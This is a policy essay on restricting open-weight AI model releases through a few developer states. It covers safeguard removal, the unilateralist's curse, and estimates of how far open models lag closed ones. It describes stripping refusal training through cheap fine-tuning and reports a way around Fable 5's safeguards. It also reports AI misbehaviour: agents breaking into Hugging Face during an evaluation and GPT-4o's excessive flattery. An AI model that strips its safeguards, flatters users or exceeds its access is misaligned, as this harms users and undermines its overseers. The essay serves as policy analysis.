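# Restricting AI model release in a few developer states as an alternative to universal agreement

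## What is a model release, and why might a state control it?

Restricting AI model release in a few developer states is a proposal for slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities without a worldwide treaty. Developer states are the few countries that host a company able to train a model at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) or within some months of it. Proponents argue that if these states could legally forbid, delay or set conditions on the publication of such models, dangerous capabilities would spread slowly even if most other governments signed nothing. The other approach is a universal agreement, meant for nearly all states whether or not they have an AI industry. Choosing between the two depends on what a release is and what a government can no longer do after one.

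### Weights, services and downloads

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, but copying its weights costs very little. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as GZERO Media reported in *Open vs. closed* (2026). If each takes up half a byte, the whole model is 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, although running it takes far more hardware.

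Moonshot put those weights online in late July 2026 for anyone to download. Publishing them was a release, and it made Kimi K3 an open-weight model. Most developers of such models keep the training data and code private, so outsiders can run and change the models but not rebuild them, even though people often call them "open source".

Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control. Customers send requests through a chat window or their own software and get answers, but they never hold the weights. This is service access, and it lets the provider watch how people use the model, refuse some requests, change the model, or switch it off.

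All of these powers were used in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards, and disputed that the flaw justified the order. It also said that it kept customers' data for 30 days to study such attempts. Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by its own account in The Free Press Journal, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. The government lifted the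 controls on 30 June, and customers had access again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order shows how much control service access preserves, because a single instruction to one company changed what users worldwide could do and could later be reversed.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered as a service, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month at the time of the paper. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI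 could have published a better one and asked people to switch, but it could not have taken back the copies they already had.

Sites that host models can delete them, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has saved or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that is already open. A state that wants to influence a release therefore has to do so before it happens.

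### Why safeguards come off

Providers protect a model in two main ways. They use filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers, and they train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. This is easier because models learn most of their knowledge early in training, well before developers teach them to refuse. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves that knowledge in place.

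Safety training has been cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team spent under $200 on computation to remove it from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older Meta model. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further on harmless material. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training undoes any model's safeguards, so designers can only hope to make removing them difficult. Microsoft and NVIDIA both signed a public letter in July 2026 against restricting Chinese open-weight models. Yet they acknowledge in joint guidance, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights.

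The most promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can recover knowledge that a model never had. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences added afterwards. However, a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt, as Tse and colleagues note. Filtering also seems to work better for some subjects than for others. It has reduced what models know about topics related to biological weapons, but it is an open question whether it can help with hacking, where attack and defence require much the same skills.

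*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness. Many providers let customers train a private variant of a hosted model, and researchers have used such a service to strip the safeguards from OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Restricting releases would leave that route open. The objection is correct, but a provider can inspect what customers submit, turn them away, or close the service, while the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do any of these things.

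### One model from training to copies

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, went through every stage from private file to public download. This account comes from Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It is therefore partly the company's description of its own conduct.

While a model is being trained, governments can restrict the inputs its developer needs, as the United States has done for years by limiting the sale of advanced chips to China. A developer's own government can also require it to disclose information. A 2023 US executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for advanced developers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*.

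Once training ends, the model exists only on machines the developer controls, and the developer's staff can begin to use it. Outsiders may not know it exists. The home government can still require tests or limit who may work with the model. The June order to Anthropic applied to internal use as well, since it covered foreign nationals among the company's own employees.

Z.AI next let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and then offered the model more widely as a service. At this stage a government can order the provider to exclude some customers, fix a fault, or shut the service down.

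Z.AI then published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Leaving theft aside, publication is the last point at which one company or one government can decide whether outsiders get the model, and this is where a release restriction applies. A state could ban publication, or it could ask for a delay, test results, or a period of service access first, which is roughly the path Z.AI says it chose for itself.

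After a model is published, people copy the file. Governments can press hosting sites to remove it and can forbid companies on their own territory to use it, but neither measure affects copies on private drives. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on companies in the US using Chinese models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected that this would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

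Finally, people modify the copies and publish the results. Few people can alter the largest models, because it takes a lot of computing power and skill. But once one capable team removes the safeguards and posts its version, people with much less skill can run it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. At this stage a government has only its general tools. It can prosecute people who cause harm, although it is unclear who should be held responsible for a model that several parties have modified. It can also strengthen defences, for instance by having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA.

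### The danger in question

A release restriction addresses misuse, in which somebody obtains a capable model and uses it to do harm that a provider might have refused to assist or at least noticed. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some misuse is already routine. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.

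There is much less evidence of catastrophic harm. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. A year earlier the NTIA, a US government agency, had concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, while recommending that the government build the capacity to monitor and act. So the case for control rests mainly on what coming models may be able to do. It gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with closed ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them less than a year behind. The case also covers only a small number of models, because for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits that release brings to researchers, small companies and poorer countries may well outweigh the added risk. Official bodies in Britain and the United States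 have described restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but no clear procedure exists for deciding when to use it, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Restricting release does not affect what developers do with the models they keep, and Amodei fears these more. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and hands to the Chinese army and security services, in which case it does not matter whether anyone can download it. Unreleased models can also cause accidents. The software developer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI incident to begin inside a leading laboratory, and points to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, during a cyber evaluation. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control off their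 list of the risks that open release amplifies, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Amodei is less sure that the two are unrelated. He counts models with "serious alignment problems", meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, among the things that are harder to manage once the weights are public.

### Every state, or only those with something to release

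The case for universal agreement rests on how easily copies of a model cross borders. Suppose every state but one forbids the release of models that could help someone build a biological weapon. If a company in the remaining state publishes such a model, people in every other state can download it. A single safe haven, meaning a state outside the agreement where the restricted activity can continue, can therefore undo everyone else's restraint. Developers might even move their work there, which an article in Tech Policy Press calls "jurisdictional arbitrage". Something similar already happens when one company publishes what another considers too dangerous to publish. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological,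 radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offered for download a model that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Amodei also argues for universality in the case of mandatory safety tests, which he says "would need to be global".

A state can serve as a safe haven only if somebody there has a dangerous model to publish, and in most states nobody does. If a country has no company near the frontier, the same models appear online whether or not it signs an agreement. On this view, it is enough to bind the states whose companies have something to release. That leaves fewer governments to persuade and places the legal duty where the decision to publish is made. Amodei's demand fits this narrower arrangement almost as well as the universal one, because the only foreign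 government he names as necessary is China's, and China is home to Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek. It is unclear whether Beijing wants this role. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Xi Jinping called in July for open source and, in the same speech, for "security and controllability". Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads a later proposal for Chinese export controls as a signal that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, even if it is not doing so now.

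## Why might a few states be enough?

The case for acting through a few developer states depends on five premises, each of which would make the proposal fail in a different way if it were false.

1. Only a few developers can produce a model with the dangerous capability. If dozens of companies and universities could train one, somebody among them would probably publish it, whatever the largest companies did.
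2. Only a few states have legal authority over those developers. If the developers were few but spread over twenty countries, negotiating with all of them would be almost as hard as a universal agreement.
3. Other people obtain the capability mainly by downloading a published model. If they could just as easily steal the weights, or train an imitation on the model's answers, a perfectly enforced restriction would change little.
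4. The governments concerned can control the decision to publish. They need a law that allows it, advance notice of the release, and the will to refuse a successful national company. Without all three, developers carry on as before.
5. Developers elsewhere cannot soon build an equivalent. If they can, the restriction works at first and stops working once an outsider catches up and publishes.

Even if all five hold, the delay may not be worth its cost, which is a separate question.

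Whether developers are and remain few depends mostly on the cost of training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the usual reason to expect few developers. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as its GPT-2, and Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. No start-up, university or open-source group could raise that much, so he concluded that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies in the world. He said his case would be weaker if more computation stopped producing better models, if better methods made training much cheaper, or if developers learned to train across many scattered sites.

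His reasoning applies to the most capable model at any given time. But a release restriction has to hold for a fixed level of capability, and smaller developers reach that level some time after the leaders. Moonshot, which published Kimi K3, is not one of the world's biggest companies.

### A simple model of release

A rough calculation shows how much partial control could achieve. Suppose that *n* developers have a model with the dangerous capability, and that each publishes it in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. Because anyone can copy a published model, one release is enough to make the capability widely available. The probability that all *n* developers hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

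Take ten developers and a *p* of 10%. The chance of a release within the year is 65%. If the states that govern eight of them forbid publication, two remain free to publish and the chance falls to 19%. If two more developers then reach the same capability outside the arrangement, it rises again to 34%. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Developers free to publish | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
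|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% | 76% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 51% |

These are chances for a single year. Over five years, two unrestricted developers at 10% a year have a 65% chance of producing at least one release, the same as ten such developers in one year. So partial control mainly delays a release. The figures also depend on perfect enforcement. If each of the eight restricted developers still had a 1% chance of publishing, through defiance or a loophole, the one-year chance of a release would be 25% instead of 19%.

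Real developers do not decide independently. If all ten always acted alike and published together in one year out of ten, the chance of a release in a given year would be only 10%, but restricting eight of them would achieve nothing, because the other two would still publish in the same years. Actual behaviour probably lies between independence and this extreme, since companies watch the same competitors and a release by one puts pressure on the rest. The restriction could also make publishing more rewarding for the two outsiders, who would have eight fewer rivals in the market for open-weight models. If that raised their *p* from 10% to 30%, the chance of a release would be 51%, and most of the benefit would be gone. Diplomatic pressure on the outsiders' governments might lower *p* instead.

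Developers also differ in how willing they are to publish, and this can matter more than their number. Suppose eight cautious companies each have a 2% chance of publishing and two enthusiasts each have a 50% chance. Without any restriction, the chance of at least one release is 79%. Restricting the eight cautious companies lowers it only to 75%, while restricting the two enthusiasts lowers it to 15%. An arrangement that attracts only governments whose companies rarely publish would therefore do very little, even if it covered most developers. China's participation matters so much because its companies publish the weights of their strong models, while the leading American developers mostly do not.

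Developers also differ in capability. A company two years behind adds nothing to this year's risk, because it has no dangerous model to publish. When a capability first appears, only one developer may have it (*n* = 1), and a single government can prevent its release. As other companies catch up, *n* grows. The states in the arrangement therefore need to act early and keep checking for new developers outside it.

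### Honest mistakes and permissive governments

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how *p* could be high even if every developer meant well. They imagine a group whose members can each take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but has to rely on an estimate of its value that may be too high or too low. The action happens if even one member's estimate is too optimistic, so the group acts too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the item.

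In their model, each estimate is the true value *V** plus a random error. If *V** is negative, the action would do harm, and the chance that one member wrongly judges it to be good is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V**), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. The chance that at least one of *N* members makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same form as before. In their example, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single member then makes this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance of a mistaken action is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten.

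An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers groups whose members lean towards optimism or caution. Optimism, which one would expect from companies judging their own products, makes mistakes more likely. General caution can offset the curse in small groups. But as long as a large enough misjudgement remains possible, the chance of a mistaken action approaches certainty as more independent members are added.

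Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everybody could defer to an existing institution, such as the law. A release restriction does this by moving the decision from companies to governments. However, they warn that when an action has international effects, deferring to national laws recreates the unilateralist's curse among governments. The government with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

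The five premises leave this problem out, because they require that developer states can control releases but not that they judge releases in the same way. With the numbers from the example, if three governments decide separately whether a harmful model may be published, the chance that at least one approves it is 40%. This is lower than the 82% for ten companies but still high, and one government's approval may allow every developer in its country to release the model. If the three governments agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of approval would drop to about 7%, provided that their errors were independent. On these assumptions, moving from three separate decisions to a joint one reduces the risk almost as much as moving from ten companies to three governments.

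The curse also has a reverse form, in which any one member can block an action that needs everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only when all its signatories have ratified it. A small arrangement has the advantage that fewer members could block it. But each member is harder to replace, and China could make this one fail by declining to join.

People who favour open release can reply that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises this objection too. It mentions Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved, and it concedes that a rule against acting alone might not have improved history overall. It answers that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse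 can be real even if it has sometimes offset an excess of deference. An online response, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises the concession. For AI models, the objection is a reason to keep a restriction narrow, because most releases have not caused catastrophes and a rule that made every developer wait for general approval would block many useful ones.

A vote among those able to act also leaves out everyone else the action affects. The 2013 version adds that better coordination may strengthen groups that are already powerful, and compares this with mafia bosses who learn to keep their cartel together. If a few developer states restricted releases, they would be deciding for the whole world, and their own companies would keep the strongest models and sell access to them. Countries without developers would have no say in losing the option of running such models themselves.

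### Weakest links

*Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts global public goods, which benefit every country if they benefit any, by how many states have to contribute. One capable state can supply a defence against asteroids. Protecting the ozone layer depends on the combined effort of many states. Eradicating polio is a "weakest link" good, because it fails if even one country does not eliminate the disease.

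Agreement among a few states might be enough because only developer states can release a dangerous model. Keeping such a model unpublished looks like a weakest-link good, since one state's failure can undo the efforts of the rest. Polio eradication is also a weakest-link good, but it needs every country's cooperation because polio can circulate in any of them. Anomaly notes in *Why Cooperate?* (2009), a review of Barrett's book, that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to matter for climate change. Most states are similarly unimportant to model releases.

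The comparison with disease eradication is imperfect in two ways. First, a single country that still has polio prevents eradication, whereas restraint by most developer states still lowers the chance of a release in any given year. Second, every country gains from being rid of polio, and other countries helped governments that could not eliminate smallpox alone. A state that restricts releases, however, gives up something it may value, such as foreign users who build on its companies' models.

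Climate policy shows a risk of limiting an agreement to a few countries. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions in only the 38 wealthiest countries, which gave more than 150 others a reason to let those countries bear the cost. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also began without some countries, but once enough had joined, it imposed trade sanctions on the rest, and nearly all of them signed. Anomaly adds that ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so treaty design cannot explain the whole difference. An agreement to restrict model release can ignore outsiders while they have no capable developers. Once an outsider has one, or attracts one by promising freedom to publish, the members need a benefit they can offer that country for joining or withhold if it stays out.

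### Who proposes binding limits

Several writers support parts of the argument, but none discussed here claims that a few states would be enough indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes closest to proposing a ban on releases. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They think that publicly releasing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because a superpower is much less likely than a terrorist group to make a biological weapon, and a published model is "irreversibly proliferated". They consider it unrealistic to protect weights from the most capable states, and aim instead to keep terrorists from obtaining them and employees from leaking them on principle.

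They propose an international prohibition on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They expect rivals to accept such limits out of self-interest. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms because neither side gained if such weapons reached uncertain hands. But they do not say that a few states would be enough, and they model the prohibition on the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty open to every country.

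For safeguards in general, Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing. They argue that best practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause mass harm. But liability takes effect after the harm, and to enforce the virologist rule, an official would still have to decide before publication whether a model broke it. Officials could use the mandatory government testing that Hendrycks and colleagues propose separately to make that decision, and the result would be much like a licence for the most dangerous models.

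Belfield is more willing to let regulators decide. He describes national rules that tighten in four phases. Developers first notify the government of large training runs, then improve their security, then accept audits of their data centres. In the last phase, which he calls "release gate regulation", a regulator can withhold permission to deploy a high-risk model until independent tests show that it is acceptably safe. The rules would apply above a training threshold that he put at 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Deployment includes offering access to a model as a service, so his gate covers more than a restriction on publishing weights would.

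One proposal begins with the jurisdictions that already had rules or bills for frontier AI in 2024, including the United States, China, the European Union and Britain. Their governments would harmonise standards so that none could undercut the others, and an international agency would later check compliance. Countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. Like the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol, this restriction would give outsiders a reason to join. It would also make it harder for countries that stay out to train an equivalent model. The restriction works only while the members control the supply of chips.

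Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they call for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, mainly because they expect that people would lose control of much more capable systems. They see action by a few states as a first stage. If American companies had a large lead, the United States could pause alone and use the time to negotiate. If the lead were small, China would have to pause as well. They expect neither arrangement to last, because other countries would eventually catch up. MIRI has also drafted a global treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

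Their plan covers model releases because publishing a model could make a later halt impossible. As one test of whether a model is too dangerous to publish, they suggest asking whether the world could still stop AI development if everyone had it. They list how a government could prevent such a publication as an unanswered research question. Their work therefore supports the claim that a few states can buy time, but counts against treating action by those states as a permanent substitute for universal agreement.

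### Shared standards and the limits of inspection

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper ask for much less. Writing in The Wire China in June 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, they recommended that the United States and China start with a working group of technical experts. The group would meet regularly to compare concerns and practices, and might later produce shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. Agreed limits on dangerous capabilities could follow. Loke and Casper write that all of this could begin without a formal treaty. Their proposal wouldn't forbid any release, at least at first, so it is only a possible route to a release restriction.

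Loke and Casper believe the American and Chinese governments have enough in common to try working together. Both promote open-weight models, and both would face a public backlash if such a model caused a disaster. Both have also begun to examine these models. China's internet regulator has urged developers to assess security flaws more carefully, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The American government's testing centre has evaluated models from DeepSeek. Loke and Casper acknowledge that either government might be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's industry.

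Their most distinctive argument is that open-weight models are easier to verify. Arms control usually stalls on how each side can check the other, but researchers anywhere can download open weights and test whether they meet an agreed standard. Neither government has to trust the other's word or admit foreign inspectors. This is largely right for a standard that applies to published models, because concealing a public release is close to impossible and both countries can run the same tests on the same file. The tests may still miss something, particularly a dangerous ability that appears only after somebody trains the model further.

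But inspectors can test the weights in this way only after their release, when anyone can already have a copy. If they find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can reverse the breach. Other countries can also detect a nuclear test only afterwards, but detecting it does not give them the bomb.

Inspecting models after release is still useful. A government that expects discovery and retaliation has more reason to control its companies. Regular tests can also reveal careless practice in models that are not yet very dangerous, in time to correct it before the next release. But if a model's first release would be the disaster, it has to be checked before publication, when the weights are still private and the advantage that Loke and Casper describe is gone. The United States would then have to trust China's test results, or China would have to let foreign experts examine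 an unreleased model, and vice versa.

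## Which states host developers whose releases would matter?

The United States and China are the only states whose own companies have clearly come within about seven months of the frontier. France probably comes next. Companies in several other countries also train models, but there is little evidence of how far behind they are. How many of these states an arrangement must include depends on how long a delay it is meant to achieve.

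If an American developer reaches a dangerous capability and its government keeps the model private, holding the capability back for *L* months would require restrictions in every state with a developer less than *L* months behind. On recent figures, the United States alone could hold it back for about four months. A one-year delay would also require China and probably France, and a two-year delay might require South Korea, Canada, Japan and others.

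### How researchers measure lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high on the same benchmark and the open-weight model's release. Z.AI released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in June 2026. It scored 51 on an index that combines several difficult benchmarks, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, however, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 60. The lag does not show how much the leading models have improved since they reached the follower's score.

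The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months, or around 7 points on the index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a slightly larger average gap of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

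These two averages do not quite match. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points would take about seven months, not four. One possible reason is that the result depends on when one measures, since a follower is closest on the day it releases a model and then falls further behind until its next one.

Individual scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the top is about level with the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in the same week as Kimi K2.6.

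The lag between Chinese and American models is longer than the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. The two lags probably differ in part because some of the best early open-weight models were American. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Meta's Llama 3 405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark, more than a year after GPT-4 appeared. China's DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open model trained to reason at length, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI have since taken the lead among open-weight models, so the recent four-month figure largely measures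 China's lag.

### Lag on dangerous skills

General scores matter less to a release restriction than skills such as hacking, which Britain's AI Security Institute tests separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the institute gave models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

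On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI warns against applying these results to skills other than hacking. It also says the results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The second warning matters more here because a restriction would apply to the capabilities that come after such a jump.

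The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also measured lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the newer model did better, matching a GPT-5.2 that was six months old. Z.AI itself placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. If that were right, it would have been two months behind at most. The estimates for this one model therefore differ by a factor of three or more:

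| Measure of GLM-5.2 | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's own claim, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Combined index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

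Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2, and some observers concluded that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and beat Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

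The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and found it well behind the best American models. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also asked each model to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

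The two institutes did not convert this gap into months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, with six as the best guess. He added that "the months are denser now". If the frontier is moving faster, a six-month lag means a larger gap in capability than it used to.

Later measurements still show China behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch's index of hacking skills as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. These lags are slightly longer than AISI's, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. The best current estimate of China's lag in dangerous skills is roughly four to seven months.

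### When the figures mislead

Benchmarks can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. The questions on a public test may have been in a model's training data, or its developer may have prepared it for that kind of test. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, compared with 75% and 87% on a well-known public test. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on the unpublished test than Opus 4.6, which is older than both of the models Z.AI had compared GLM-5.2 with. Easy tests also hide differences. All five models that CAISI compared scored 95% or more in mathematics, so those scores are almost no help in judging how far apart the models are.

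Release dates cause a similar error, because a company may use a model internally for months before outsiders see it. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* asserts that Anthropic already had Mythos in February 2026, whereas Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. It estimates that this difference alone turns an apparent gap of under two months into one of about six. If so, the American government has more time to act than the published lags imply, provided it knows which models its companies have not released.

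Other problems make the follower look weaker than it is. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who download a model can put in that effort and can also retrain it for a particular task. Price also matters, because an attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

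The official comparisons also use American models with some safeguards switched off, versions that ordinary customers cannot get. This is the right way to compare the models' abilities, but the practical gap for misuse may be smaller than the measured one. An attacker has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse and a weaker one that will help, and in the joint tests Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

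A model that lags the frontier can still be dangerous. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A government choosing which developers to cover should therefore ask when their models will gain a particular dangerous skill, and use their distance from the frontier only as a rough guide.

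### A census of developer states

The table lists states that host a company training its own models, with one or more examples for each. The last three columns give each model's lag at release. An empty cell means the sources used here give no date, weight status or comparable measurement.

| State | Developer and model | Date | Weights public | Under 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |
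|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Fable 5 | June 2026 | No | At the frontier | | |
| Britain (shared with the United States) | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No | At the frontier | | |
| China | Z.AI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | 3.4 to 4 months on some tests | 6 to 7 months on others | |
| China | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | | About 6 months (a blogger's estimate) | |
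| China | Z.AI, GLM-5.3 | 2026 | Yes | | 6 to 7 months, hacking | |
| France | Mistral, Medium 3 | May 2025 | No | | About 8 months | |
| France | Mistral, Large 4 | October 2026 | Yes | | | |
| Canada | Cohere, Command A+ | | | | | |
| South Korea | Naver, HyperCLOVA X | | | | | |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models | | | | | |
| Japan | Preferred Networks, PLaMo | | | | | |
| Israel | AI21 Labs, Jamba | | | | | |

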